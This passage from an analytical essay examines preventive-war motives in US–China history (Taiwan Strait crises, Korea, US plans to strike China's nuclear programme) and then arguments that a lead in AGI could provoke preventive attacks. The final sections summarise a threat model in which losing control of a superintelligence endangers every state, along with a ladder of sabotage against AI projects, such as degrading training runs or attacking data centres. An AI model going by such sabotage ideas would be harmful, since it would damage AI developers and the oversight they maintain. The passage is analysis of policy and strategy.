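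But Mao also had a domestic reason to want a crisis. He was launching the Great Leap Forward, a drive for rapid industrialisation and collective farming that ended in famine. On 5 September he said that a tense situation could mobilise the population for the Leap. Fravel accepts that this explains why the shelling began when it did. However, the military preparations had begun months earlier. In January the air force submitted its plan to move aircraft opposite Taiwan, and in April local commanders submitted one for an artillery blockade. China therefore seems to have prepared to use force because it feared decline, and to have acted in August because of the Great Leap.

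The end of the crisis is better evidence of what Mao wanted. On 30 September, after China had shelled Jinmen and Mazu for five weeks, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles hinted that the United States would accept a Nationalist withdrawal from the islands as part of a ceasefire. This would have been a good offer if China had mainly wanted territory or a victory to show its own people. Zhou saw it as an attempt to trade the two small islands for Taiwan. Mao decided to leave them in Nationalist hands because a withdrawal would have cut the last physical link between Taiwan and the mainland, a loss he thought would be permanent.

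Mao's demands were also very large. On the day the shelling began, he told senior colleagues that China wanted American forces to leave Taiwan altogether. Their withdrawal would have shifted the local balance of military power, which is the kind of concession that counts under the second test.

### Missiles without a battle, 1995–96

American support for Taiwan fell after the early 1960s. President Nixon promised in 1972 to withdraw American forces from the island, and Washington recognised Beijing in 1979. Fravel's theory predicts that China would then have little reason to fight over Taiwan, and it did not use force there for decades.

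China's position began to weaken again when Taiwan became a democracy. Support for independence rose from 8 per cent in 1989 to 27 per cent in 1994, and President Lee Teng-hui spoke more and more openly of Taiwan as a separate country. The United States sold Taiwan F-16s and upgraded its official contacts with Taipei. In May 1995 it gave Lee a visa to speak at Cornell University, where he had studied.

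China had reason to think that American promises would not hold. A month before Washington granted the visa, Secretary of State Warren Christopher had assured the Chinese foreign minister that doing so would be inconsistent with America's unofficial relationship with Taiwan. In 1982 the United States had also promised to reduce arms sales to the island gradually, but ten years later it approved the F-16 sale. This resembles a small-scale commitment problem, because Beijing could not make later American governments keep the promises it had extracted.

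China fired six ballistic missiles into the sea near Taiwan in July 1995 and held a series of exercises that autumn. In March 1996, shortly before Taiwan's first democratic presidential election, it fired more missiles close to the island's ports, and President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups. Drawing on interviews with former officials and other experts in the United States and Taiwan, Gunness and Saunders (2022) conclude in *Averting Escalation and Avoiding War* that Beijing saw Taiwanese President Lee Teng-hui's visit to the United States as the culmination of a push towards independence and as a sign that American policy might be changing, and that it wanted to reverse both trends. They add that President Jiang Zemin was politically weaker than the hardliners on Taiwan policy, which gave him a domestic reason to act tough.

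Whether the 1995–96 Taiwan Strait crisis counts as a use of force is debatable. Chinese and Taiwanese forces fought no battle, and American intelligence agencies agreed at the time that China was putting on a show of force. Fravel calls it a "borderline case" but includes it because the missile tests of March 1996 effectively blockaded Taiwan's two main ports. Without it, his data would contain no Chinese use of force over Taiwan after 1958.

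The preventive motive in the 1995 crisis is also doubtful, or at least weak, by Levy's definition, which covers only shifts in military power. In the 1950s China was worried about fighters, missiles and an alliance. In 1995 it was worried mostly about elections and a visa, although the F-16s were part of the background. The crisis does show a preventive motive if political change counts as a form of decline.

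The two levels of motive also differed in this crisis. In the mid-1990s China's military and economic power was growing, but its position in the Taiwan dispute was weakening.

### August 2022

China responded in a similar way when Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. It fired missiles into the waters around the island and held large exercises, but again there was no fighting. The main exercises began after Pelosi had left, so they could only discourage later visits.

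Fravel's two components explain this response poorly. China still held none of Taiwan, but its military reach had grown enormously. Stares and Sacks write in *The Next Taiwan Crisis Won't Be Like the Last* that China can now threaten the American bases and forces vital to Taiwan's defence. The political trends do fit a decline. Support for unification has fallen in Taiwan, where China's crackdown in Hong Kong has strengthened the belief that Beijing would not keep its promises after a takeover. China may therefore have been trying to stop a political decline even though its military position had strengthened, which would be at most a dispute-level motive.

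Some analysts think a larger window is closing for China. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Closing Window* (2025) describes "strategic compression", in which a state's long-term ambitions run into structural limits, narrowing its options and shortening its timelines. On this view, Beijing could gamble on a crisis to preserve the regime's legitimacy. If Chinese leaders believed this about their national power as a whole, they might well have a general preventive motive.

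The public evidence does not settle whether Xi Jinping expects China to decline. Stares and Sacks report that he has said the Taiwan question cannot keep being passed to future generations, and that he has told the military to be able to take the island by 2027. He may be impatient because he thinks time is running out. But a leader who expected China to become stronger would also set targets for new capabilities, and would have less reason to fight before reaching them.

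### Korea and the closing window

China's entry into the Korean War is a more serious problem for the claim. Fravel leaves it out of his data on territorial disputes, but it is a central example for the broader theory in *Windows and War*, where Christensen connected Beijing's use of force to its leaders' view of long-term trends. *What Will Drive China to War?* summarises his argument as being that the Communist Party goes to war, even against much stronger opponents, when a window of vulnerability opens near China's borders or a window of opportunity to secure disputed areas is closing.

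North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. President Truman sent American troops to defend the South under a United Nations mandate and put the US Seventh Fleet between Taiwan and the mainland. China moved soldiers to the Korean border over the summer. By July its leaders had made an American advance into North Korea their condition for intervening. At a meeting on 13 August, Chinese commanders agreed that if the United States controlled all of Korea, it would follow Japan's old invasion route into northern China, and they asked where China would then have to resist. They were worried about a later war on worse terms, which Levy lists among the consequences of decline.

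The Americans landed at Inchon in September, routed the North Korean army and crossed into the North on 7 October. Telegrams between Beijing and Moscow show how the Chinese decision developed during those weeks:

1. On 1 October Stalin asked for at least five or six Chinese divisions. Mao had drafted a telegram agreeing to send troops but never sent it, because many of his colleagues opposed the idea. He replied instead that intervention could have extremely serious consequences.
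2. On 5 October Stalin (1950), in *Letter, Cde. Filippov [Stalin] for Mao Zedong*, answered that the United States was not ready for a big war and that Japan could not yet help it. If war was inevitable, he wrote, it was better to fight now than in a few years, when a rearmed Japan would be America's ally and the two would have all of Korea as a base. The Chinese Politburo resolved the same day to send troops if the Soviets gave support.
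3. Late on 6 October the Soviet ambassador delivered this letter. Roshchin (1950), in *Ciphered Telegram No. 25348, Roshchin to Filippov [Stalin]*, reported that Mao fully agreed. Mao said that "if one goes to war, then, unquestionably, one should go to war now", and that he had just told the Politburo something similar.
4. On 8 October Stalin (1950), in *Letter from Feng Xi (Stalin) to Kim Il Sung (via Shtytkov)*, told the North Korean leader that Mao had first refused but now promised nine divisions.
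5. On 12 October Mao halted the operation after Stalin backed away from providing air cover. The Politburo decided to go ahead the next day, and Chinese troops began crossing the Yalu River into Korea on 19 October.

Mao's words to Roshchin are a very direct statement of preventive reasoning, but there are reasons to be careful with them. They come from an ambassador's report to Stalin, and Mao had a strong reason to agree with Stalin's analysis because he was asking for Soviet aircraft, artillery and transport in the same conversation. His statement was also conditional, so it explains the timing of a war but not the decision to fight one. Mao then hesitated several times, mostly over Soviet help. The simple bargaining model predicts this, because losing air cover raised the expected losses from fighting, whatever China feared from waiting.

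Mao's main reason for intervening in Korea, the threat from American troops on China's border, is easier to establish because he and other leaders gave it repeatedly. On 13 October 1950 he told Roshchin, the Soviet ambassador, that American troops there would be a constant menace to the northeast, where China had most of its heavy industry. Marshal Peng Dehuai, who later commanded the Chinese force, argued that an American army on the Yalu and in Taiwan could find an excuse to invade whenever it liked. The director of the CIA told Truman on 1 November that the Chinese probably did fear an invasion.

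China's intervention in Korea is better described as preventive than as preemptive or simply defensive. A hostile army was marching towards China, but Chinese leaders were not expecting an attack within days. Their arguments were mostly about what the United States might do from Korea in later years.

It is harder to say whether this was a general motive. China had no claim to the land it fought over in Korea, and its leaders feared for the security of the whole country. Stalin's point about Japan concerned the balance of power across East Asia. According to Fravel, Christensen's preventive logic is about China's overall position in the international system, and Korea supports that reading better than any of the Taiwan crises.

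Still, the change Mao feared most was the arrival of an American army on his border. The United States was already far more powerful than China. Its economy was more than four times as large, and in 1950 it had 299 nuclear warheads while China had none. By 1953 it had 1,169. Chinese leaders took those weapons seriously, but their recorded arguments for entering the war concerned Korea and what the Americans could do from there, not the growth of the American arsenal.

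### Sovereignty and signalling

The Taiwan crises could have been about sovereignty, as a defender of the claim might reply, and still have produced a preventive motive. Zhou said in 1955 that China's relationship with Chiang's government was an internal matter. Sovereignty explains why Beijing thought Taiwan was worth a crisis, but decline helps explain why it acted in 1954 and not in 1964. *Taiwan and the Danger of a Sino-American War* (Chan 2024) argues that strategic interests and security drive the dispute over Taiwan more than sovereignty or national reunification does.

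The case for signalling is stronger. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* describes a pattern in which Beijing threatens force to deter an opponent, then uses it if deterrence fails. Korea fits this pattern well. On 2 October 1950 Zhou asked the Indian ambassador to warn Washington that China would enter the war if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, the old border between North and South. China wanted the Americans to stop, whereas a state set on preventive war would have had little reason to give a warning that its opponent might heed.

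A government can of course send a signal because it is afraid of decline, and this is how Fravel interprets the Taiwan crises. What matters is whether the other side can make the fear go away. He describes three occasions when the United States did so:

- In 1962, during the famine that followed the Great Leap, Chiang prepared to invade the mainland, and China sent five divisions to the coast. An American diplomat told the Chinese that Washington would not support an attack.
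- In 1999 Lee described relations between Taiwan and China as "special state-to-state" relations. Clinton telephoned Jiang to repeat that the United States still had a one-China policy, under which it does not recognise Taiwan as a separate state.
- In 2002 Lee's successor, Chen Shui-bian, spoke of "one country on each side" of the strait. American officials said that they did not support independence.

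China did not use force on any of these occasions. In the bargaining model, assurances like these should not help, because a rising state cannot commit itself to future restraint. They probably helped here because Washington did not have to give up any power. It was describing a policy it already had reasons to follow, and Beijing could watch what it did next. A fear that a phone call can reduce is much easier to manage than a fear of the rival's growth itself, although the 1995 visa shows that assurances can fail.

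### What is left of "absence"

Preventive motives played some part in the crises of the 1950s. China's leaders fought in Korea partly because they expected to be in a worse position later, and they shelled Jinmen partly to prevent Taiwan's permanent separation from China. Whether such motives were also present in 1995–96 and 2022 depends on whether political change counts as decline.

Korea, the crisis with the strongest preventive motive, led to a war between Chinese and American forces, which supports the idea that such motives are dangerous. But the two Taiwan crises of the 1950s also involved a preventive motive, and they ended without such a war. So the crises that ended peacefully were not all quarrels over apologies or the return of a crew. Both Taiwan crises should be included in the reference class, even though China was then so much weaker than the United States that it had strong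 reasons to avoid fighting American forces.

The record can support the claim that Chinese leaders rarely, if ever, acted from a general preventive motive, but not the broader claim that past crises lacked a preventive motive. Fravel deliberately separates decline in a dispute from decline in a country's overall position, and his evidence is almost entirely about the first. In the Taiwan crises, Chinese leaders feared losing the island for good. There is no good evidence that they acted because they expected America's total power to grow beyond their reach. Korea is the partial exception, because of the danger to China's industrial northeast and Stalin's warning about Japan.

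## American plans to attack China's nuclear programme, 1960–64

American leaders feared China's overall power in the early 1960s, though Chinese leaders may rarely have acted out of the same fear of America. President Kennedy and his advisers considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before it could test a bomb, but the planning led neither to an attack nor to an open crisis. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) reconstructed the episode from declassified documents.

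Mao had decided in January 1955, during the first Taiwan Strait crisis, to build a nuclear bomb. The next year he told the Politburo that China needed one if it did not want other countries to bully it, according to Burr's *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (2014).

### Kennedy's view of a Chinese test

One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". In January 1963 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA, John McCone, that Kennedy believed a nuclear China would upset world politics intolerably, and that the United States should be ready to take some form of action unless China stopped. Later that month Kennedy told the National Security Council that the Chinese would be "our major antagonists of the late 60's and beyond".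 He said the main purpose of the nuclear test ban he was negotiating with the Soviet Union was to halt or delay the Chinese bomb.

These statements are good evidence of a general preventive motive because they were private and concerned a rival's future power. The planned targets are also consistent with that motive, because the nuclear facilities were the source of the power Kennedy feared.

Officials feared a Chinese bomb's effect on other countries more than a Chinese attack on American cities. In 1961 State Department planners expected a Chinese nuclear test to persuade many Asians that communism was "the wave of the future" and to make their governments loosen their ties with Washington. CIA analysts worried that other countries would want bombs of their own. Kennedy feared for the American position in Asia, but losing that position would have been much less serious than lasting subordination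 to a rival.

Some of the early proposals were peaceful. George McGhee, who ran policy planning at the State Department, suggested helping India to test a bomb first. Secretary of State Dean Rusk refused because he thought that spreading nuclear weapons would take the United States down "a jungle path from which I see no exit". Rusk approved a propaganda campaign, partly meant to make Asians respond to a Chinese test by asking why it had taken so long.

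### Gaps in the intelligence

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which is made in a reactor, or highly enriched uranium, which China planned to make in a gaseous diffusion plant. American analysts assumed that China would use plutonium in its first bomb, as the other nuclear powers had, because it would need much less plutonium than uranium.

From 1961 Taiwanese pilots flew American U-2 spy planes over the mainland, and American satellites photographed much more of it. But analysts misread two of the most important sites:

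- At Baotou they thought they had found a small plutonium reactor. The site was actually a plant for making nuclear fuel components.
- At Lanzhou they recognised a gaseous diffusion plant, but thought it had room for only about 1,800 of the 4,000 stages needed to make weapons-grade uranium. It was months away from producing enough for a bomb.

In July 1963 the analysts estimated that China could test a bomb in early 1964, but that late 1964 or 1965 was more probable. They added that a test could come at any time if China had another reactor they had not found. Anyone planning an attack had to rely on the same photographs the analysts used.

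### The approach to Khrushchev

Kennedy hoped that the growing quarrel between China and the Soviet Union would make joint action with the Soviets possible. In January 1963 the diplomat Averell Harriman wrote to him that the United States and the Soviet Union could together compel China to stop its nuclear programme, "threatening to take out the facilities if necessary".

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed forces, studied ways to make China accept a test ban. Their options ranged from diplomatic pressure and blockades to an attack with a tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, told the defence secretary in April that overt force was unrealistic because China might retaliate, and might not comply with a treaty even if it gave in and signed one. The Chiefs thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether China gave in quickly or the conflict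 escalated.

In May, Bundy invited the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, to discuss the Chinese bomb privately. Dobrynin instead objected to American plans for a NATO missile force that would give West Germany a role in decisions about nuclear weapons. Kennedy was willing to consider giving up that force to get Soviet help. At a White House meeting on 21 June, William Foster, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said that with Soviet cooperation China could be handled "even if it required an accidental drop on their facilities". Burr presumes that Foster meant a bombing.

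Harriman went to Moscow in July to negotiate the test ban treaty. Kennedy instructed him to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act to limit or prevent China's nuclear development, or accept American action. Khrushchev agreed to the treaty but was not interested in either proposal on China. He told Harriman that the bomb would make China more restrained, because countries without nuclear weapons shouted the loudest. A Chinese delegation had just broken off bitter ideological talks in Moscow, and Burr and Richelson think it would have been too politically damaging for Khrushchev to discuss action against another communist country.

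### Raids and air strikes

On 31 July William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and a senior Pentagon official, asked the Joint Chiefs to plan a conventional attack on the facilities. The next day Kennedy told reporters that he would like to take steps to make a nuclear-armed China less likely.

In September Chiang Kai-shek's son, Chiang Ching-kuo, who ran Taiwan's security services, visited Washington and proposed a commando raid with American transport and technical help. McGeorge Bundy was interested, but he warned against anything that might start a major war or reunite China with the Soviet Union. Kennedy asked whether planes could carry 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou without being shot down. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. McCone and Chiang Ching-kuo still agreed to set up a group to study raids.

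Planning continued that autumn, before and after Kennedy's assassination on 22 November:

- In early November the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Maxwell Taylor, was dissatisfied with an air plan that his staff had drawn up.
- On 18 November he sent the other Chiefs a paper on how to prevent or delay the Chinese bomb, listed as "Unconventional Warfare Program BRAVO".
- A Taiwanese attempt to fly a U-2 with an infrared camera over Baotou failed. The Americans had wanted to know whether the supposed reactor was running, because they would not bomb a hot one.
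- In mid-December the Chiefs finished a plan for a conventional air attack. It needed a large number of sorties, which is probably why they also proposed looking into a nuclear attack on the same sites.

### Robert Johnson's case against an attack

While the military planned, Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist in the State Department, examined how much a Chinese bomb would actually matter. Johnson (1963), in *A Chinese Communist Nuclear Detonation and Nuclear Capability*, concluded that it would not change the balance of military power in Asia "for the indefinite future". His reasoning went roughly as follows:

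1. American nuclear forces could reach China, but for many years Chinese forces would be unable to reach the United States. The Americans had more than 29,000 warheads by 1964, according to *China versus the United States*.
2. China would be able to do serious damage to American bases in Asia, but the United States could destroy China as a functioning state. China was therefore very unlikely to use nuclear weapons first unless its own territory came under serious attack.
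3. The bomb's only direct military value to China would be to deter such an attack. The United States would lose the freedom to attack China with nuclear weapons at little risk, but it already had strong political reasons not to do that.
4. China's first bombers and missiles would be easy to destroy on the ground. Its leaders would have to assume that the United States might attack them in a crisis, which could make China more cautious.
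5. Even if China had a hundred weapons and struck first, slightly reinforced American forces in the Pacific could destroy enough of the remainder to end the threat to the American position there. Johnson took this from a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force.
6. To become a first-rank nuclear power, China would have to industrialise and catch up with two countries that were far ahead. By then it would have even more to lose from a war.

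Johnson did expect China to cause political trouble by testing American commitments with limited military pressure and using the bomb to discourage its neighbours from asking for American help. He proposed reassuring allies and keeping enough conventional forces in the region to respond quickly.

In April 1964, *The Bases for Direct Action Against Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* (Johnson 1964) estimated that an attack would put the facilities out of operation for perhaps four to five years at best. The United States would then have to decide whether to attack again in worse circumstances. A more lasting effect would require destroying research facilities, which aerial photographs could not identify, and probably killing the researchers. The United States also could not be sure it had found every production site. If China kept making weapons after an attack, Washington would have to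 explain a "half-finished" effort.

China might also retaliate against Taiwan, leaving Washington to choose between escalating and letting down an ally. Other countries would probably consider an unprovoked attack dangerous, and Chinese propaganda could portray it as an attempt to keep non-white countries militarily inferior. An attack would also contradict Washington's assurances to Asian governments that a Chinese bomb did not matter much.

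A covert raid would be politically easier but might not work. Johnson reported that a hundred commandos might overwhelm the guards at one site and damage key equipment before the Chinese killed them. They would have great difficulty destroying the site completely. The Chinese would also tighten security at the other sites after a raid, so the raiders would have to hit all the sites at once.

Johnson wrote that attacking early would be better than attacking later, because China would eventually have a stockpile that no attack could be sure of destroying, and other governments would come to accept China as a nuclear power. In terms of the bargaining model, he accepted that the chance of success would fall, but he thought the United States could tolerate the position it would be in later and that the drawbacks of attacking were too great.

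Johnson's view did not convince everyone. McGeorge Bundy complained that a paper based on it "defused the issue too much". In October 1964 a Pentagon office predicted that by 1980 any serious conflict with China could kill 100 million Americans. George Rathjens, an arms control official, argued that losing two or three major cities would devastate the United States far more than China. He also thought Johnson had given too little weight to discouraging other countries from building nuclear weapons.

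### The decision and the test

In August 1964 satellite photographs showed a tower at Lop Nur, in China's western desert, and analysts recognised the place as a nuclear test site. The CIA still expected no test before the end of the year, because it did not think China had enough plutonium.

On 15 September McGeorge Bundy, Rusk, McCone and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, agreed that letting the test happen was better than "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They would consider an attack if the United States and China were already fighting, and they still wanted to ask the Soviet Union about joint action. President Lyndon Johnson approved their recommendations the same day. When Bundy approached Dobrynin again ten days later, the ambassador took a Chinese bomb for granted and said it had no importance against either superpower.

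China tested its bomb on 16 October. Within days American scientists found from the radioactive debris that the bomb contained uranium, not plutonium. Hughes (1964) admitted in *The Chinese Test* that the State Department had not anticipated this in its earlier estimates. The mistake supported Robert Johnson's doubts about an attack, because a raid on Baotou, the site Kennedy had asked Chiang about, would have left the enrichment plant at Lanzhou untouched. Johnson himself had wrongly thought the Lanzhou plant was incomplete.

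President Johnson told the public that the military significance of the test "should not be overestimated". A State Department paper from the same day, *Implications of A Chinese Communist Nuclear Detonation and Nuclear Capability*, repeated Robert Johnson's argument about the great difference between American and Chinese forces.

### How serious were the plans?

The historian Gordon Chang first documented in 1988 that Kennedy had considered using force. McGeorge Bundy replied in a book the same year that this had been "talk, not serious planning or real intent". Burr and Richelson found that it had gone well beyond talk and that Bundy had taken a leading part. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*, Bundy wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, but Burr and Richelson caution that he may only have meant that he wanted more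 analysis.

Historians also disagree about what Kennedy wanted from Khrushchev. Chang, Burr and Richelson think Harriman's instructions covered joint military action if necessary. Lawrence Freedman thinks Kennedy had no specific idea in mind and was not really pressing for a strike. The instructions fit their interpretation somewhat better than Freedman's, since Kennedy asked whether Khrushchev would accept American action against the programme.

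Bundy was therefore probably wrong about the planning, but he may have been right about the intent. Armed forces prepare many plans that they never use, and Kennedy was sceptical when Chiang proposed an actual operation. Some of the most important evidence is unavailable, including the BRAVO study and the records of the planning group with Taiwan.

### Why the United States held back

The United States probably ruled out acting alone mainly because it judged that it could tolerate a Chinese bomb. Kennedy had called such a bomb intolerable before anyone had analysed the question thoroughly, and he probably never saw Robert Johnson's work. Rusk sent President Johnson a summary of it in May 1964, four months before the decision, but there is no proof that it changed the president's mind.

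This reason for restraint might not hold for AGI. Robert Johnson could assume that China would remain far behind after its first test, but a government that feared a decisive strategic advantage would assume that the first state to build AGI would keep pulling ahead.

The lack of a Soviet partner was another reason the United States did not attack. In September 1964, months after Robert Johnson had finished his studies, the president's advisers were still interested in a joint attack with the Soviet Union. They evidently still had a preventive motive but were unwilling to accept the risks of acting alone. The Soviet Union was China's formal ally, so its consent would have made a wider war less likely.

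No third country would have quite that role in a crisis over AGI, but China can now deter an attack itself. It could not hit an American city in 1964, whereas an American attack today would risk nuclear retaliation. That risk is a stronger reason for restraint than any President Johnson faced, provided that AGI does not remove it.

The 1964 election seems less important. President Johnson was campaigning as the peace candidate against the hawkish Barry Goldwater, and Burr and Richelson cannot say whether this was decisive. But he approved the approach to Dobrynin in the middle of the campaign, and he did not attack after he won. His wish to keep China out of the war in Vietnam outlasted the campaign and probably explains more of his restraint. A crisis over AGI also may not begin near an election.

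An attack was less attractive because the United States knew little about the targets and might fail to destroy them. Even a successful attack would only delay China's bomb. In a crisis over AGI, large data centres should be easier to find than a small reactor was in 1963, and some writers already propose striking them. Copies of software and researchers' knowledge would be much harder to destroy, as Robert Johnson found was true of China's nuclear expertise.

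Delay could also matter more in a race to AGI. In 1964, setting China back four or five years seemed to achieve too little, because it would still have got the bomb eventually. A state that expected to reach AGI within a year might see great value in delaying its rival by even a few months.

### The Soviet Union in 1969

The Soviet Union later considered the kind of attack it had refused to discuss with Kennedy. In August 1969, during fighting on the Chinese border, Moscow threatened action against China's nuclear capability and sounded out foreign governments on how they would react. Burr and Richelson say it is unclear whether the Soviet leaders meant the threat, and they did not attack.

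Only five years earlier, Dobrynin had told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons would not matter to the Soviet Union. A government can evidently become much more worried about a rival's programme in a short time, so an early judgement that the programme is tolerable may not last. The 1969 case is closer to a possible AGI crisis than the American one in that the Soviet threat came during an open confrontation. But it's hard to tell how much the bomb motivated that threat, because the two countries were already fighting over their border.

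### Why a list of crises omits this case

Lists of crises normally contain confrontations that both governments knew they were in. In 1963–64 the United States did not publicly demand that China dismantle its nuclear programme, and it gave no ultimatum. Most of the planning also stayed secret for decades. Robert Johnson's second study was still classified when Burr and Richelson wrote in 2000, and the State Department's published record of the meeting on 21 June 1963 omitted Foster's remark about an "accidental drop".

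Leaving the case out makes the general preventive motive look rarer than it was. American leaders had this motive in 1963 but decided not to act on it, so there was no crisis to list. The US–China crises after Korea may have lacked the motive, but that does not show that the two governments never had it.

The omission also distorts any estimate of how dangerous the motive is. For a war that grows out of a crisis, the risk has two parts:

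chance of war = chance that the motive leads to a crisis × chance that the crisis leads to war

Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments had a preventive-war motive ten times, that two of those cases became crises, and that one of the two ended in war. Someone who looked only at the crises would conclude that the motive leads to war half the time, when the real figure is one in ten. The events of 1960–64 are evidence about how likely the motive is to lead to a crisis, but they provide much less evidence about how likely a crisis is to lead to war, which is what matters once a crisis over AGI has begun.

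The formula also leaves out surprise attacks, which can start a war without a prior crisis. The commando raid Chiang proposed would have been such an attack. Similar cases may remain secret, particularly on the Chinese side, where far fewer records are open.

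## The case that a crisis over an AGI lead is a different kind

In 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided that the United States could tolerate a Chinese bomb. Some writers on AI think that no government could make the same judgement about a rival's lead in AGI once it understood what the lead meant. Their argument has five steps:

1. AGI, or the superintelligence that may follow it, could give one state a decisive strategic advantage.
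2. A small lead could become a large one, because AI can speed up AI research.
3. The state that fell behind could not recover.
4. The leader could not make a believable promise of restraint.
5. The rival might therefore act before the lead was complete.

The most debated version of this case is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI.

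### How a small lead could become decisive

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its rivals in most ways, for example with a cyberweapon that destroyed their infrastructure, but the rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would have escaped that threat, perhaps by tracking submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building a missile defence that stopped any retaliation. The argument is much stronger if AGI leads to a strategic monopoly, because a state that kept its nuclear deterrent could still refuse its rival's most extreme demands.

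Nobody knows how likely it is that a country which develops superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Delaney thinks the chance is better than 50 per cent. A reader who had also investigated the question replied that it was below 10 per cent.

The second step depends on what Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year, and a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's speed.

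This is their answer to the objection that the United States and China are only months apart in AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the early stages of such a feedback loop may already be visible, since AI coding agents now do a crucial share of AI engineering.

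Speed also matters because a crisis over an AGI lead fits the argument only if people expect AGI to result quickly in something far more powerful. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) points out that if AI's military value grew gradually, other states could keep up with projects of their own. AGI might spread through economies as electricity did, and then the country that used it best would gain more than the country that built it first. For this reason, the paper is about superintelligence and not AGI.

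The third step is that the leader could keep its advantage by using its AI to interfere with rivals' projects while it built up its economy, industry and finally its armed forces. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes it as plausible that at some point the leader could maintain its advantage indefinitely. Levy expected the preventive motive to be strongest when a shift in power was large, fast and permanent, as this one would be.

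### Why the leader's promises would fail

Delaney uses Fearon's commitment problem to argue that the country leading in AGI could not credibly promise not to use its advantage against others. States keep treaties partly because other countries can punish violations by cutting trade or military cooperation. By definition, nobody could punish a state with a decisive strategic advantage, so it could break its earlier promises whenever it wished.

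Delaney adds that if the leading country could guarantee that it would respect other countries and share its new wealth, they would much prefer accepting its superintelligence to risking a nuclear war.

He also thinks private information would make a bargain harder. Satellites can show how large a data centre is, but not which algorithms it runs or how capable the resulting AI is. Spies inside the leading project could reduce this uncertainty, although what they found might frighten their government more.

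Patell and Guest describe two further reasons to doubt a promise. Restraint today is weak evidence of how a government would behave once it no longer had to fear anyone, and a penalty that looks large now might seem trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer. A president who sincerely promises restraint may also lose office, or come to want more once domination is possible.

They put these ideas into a formal model in which the threatened state loses c if it goes to war and a larger amount, V, if it is dominated. It loses c for certain if it attacks, but if it waits, it loses V only if the leading state turns out to be aggressive. It therefore does better by attacking when the chance that the leading state is aggressive is greater than c/V. That threshold is one half if domination is twice as bad as war, and one in ten if domination is ten times as bad.

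In this model, the leader could not reassure its rival by making a sacrifice as a gesture of goodwill, because an aggressive leader would make the same sacrifice, having even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an attack. In the simplest version, a promise works only if the leader would lose at least as much by breaking it as it could gain by domination. The model assumes that the leader is certain to get a decisive advantage, but Patell and Guest think a rival would be much less sure of this in practice.

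The state leading in AGI might be dangerous even if it were completely sincere. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if a state lost control of a superintelligence, every other state's survival would be at risk. A government that feared this would have a reason to stop a rival's project even if it trusted the rival's intentions. Because it would fear the AI rather than the rival's growing power, its motive would not be preventive in Levy's sense, but it could lead to the same attack.

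### Sabotage before the lead is complete

Hendrycks and colleagues expect threatened states to respond with sabotage. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. Any state that makes a bid for dominance through AI must expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. They describe a ladder of increasingly severe measures:

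1. Spying on developers' communications and facilities
2. Covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run so that the finished AI performs badly
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them
4. Physical attacks on the same targets
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI

They think AI projects are easy to attack. No current defence can protect above-ground data centres from hypersonic missiles, and building one underground would take three to five times as long. They also think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, because cyberattacks could be enough.

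Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas sabotage under MAIM would come before the rival had done any harm. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call this preemption, though by Levy's definitions it is preventive. They argue that a bid for total dominance can itself count as an act of war, and that sabotage would then be self-defence.

None of them predicts that war must follow. They present MAIM as a way to avoid it, because a government that expects sabotage may never bid for dominance. They want states to explain in advance which activities would provoke which responses, and to build data centres far from cities. Hendrycks and Khoja think that without such measures, a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' best models.

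Katzke and Futerman reach the risk of war from a different direction. They examine the claim that the United States must build superintelligence first because a Chinese lead would be intolerable. If that is true, an American lead would be just as intolerable to China, so the reason for racing is also a reason for China to attack. They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

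- *China does not understand the stakes.* But then China is not racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
- *The United States keeps its progress secret.* They think this is unlikely, because a project of this size would show in its energy use, its construction and its supply chains.
- *China believes it has a good chance of winning.* That requires a very close race, which would leave the United States no spare time for safety work.

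Spying creates a similar problem. The United States will not keep its lead for long if China can steal American models, but preventing the theft gives China more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might risk a limited strike with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, hoping that neither side would want a nuclear war.

The paper assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage and that states would act rationally on that knowledge. Its argument is therefore strong against people who want to race for that advantage, but it does not show that governments will see things this way. The paper does mention a war game about a race to superintelligence in which players who fell behind regularly went to war. This is weak evidence, because a player who starts a war in a game does not have to live with the result.

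### Delaney's odds

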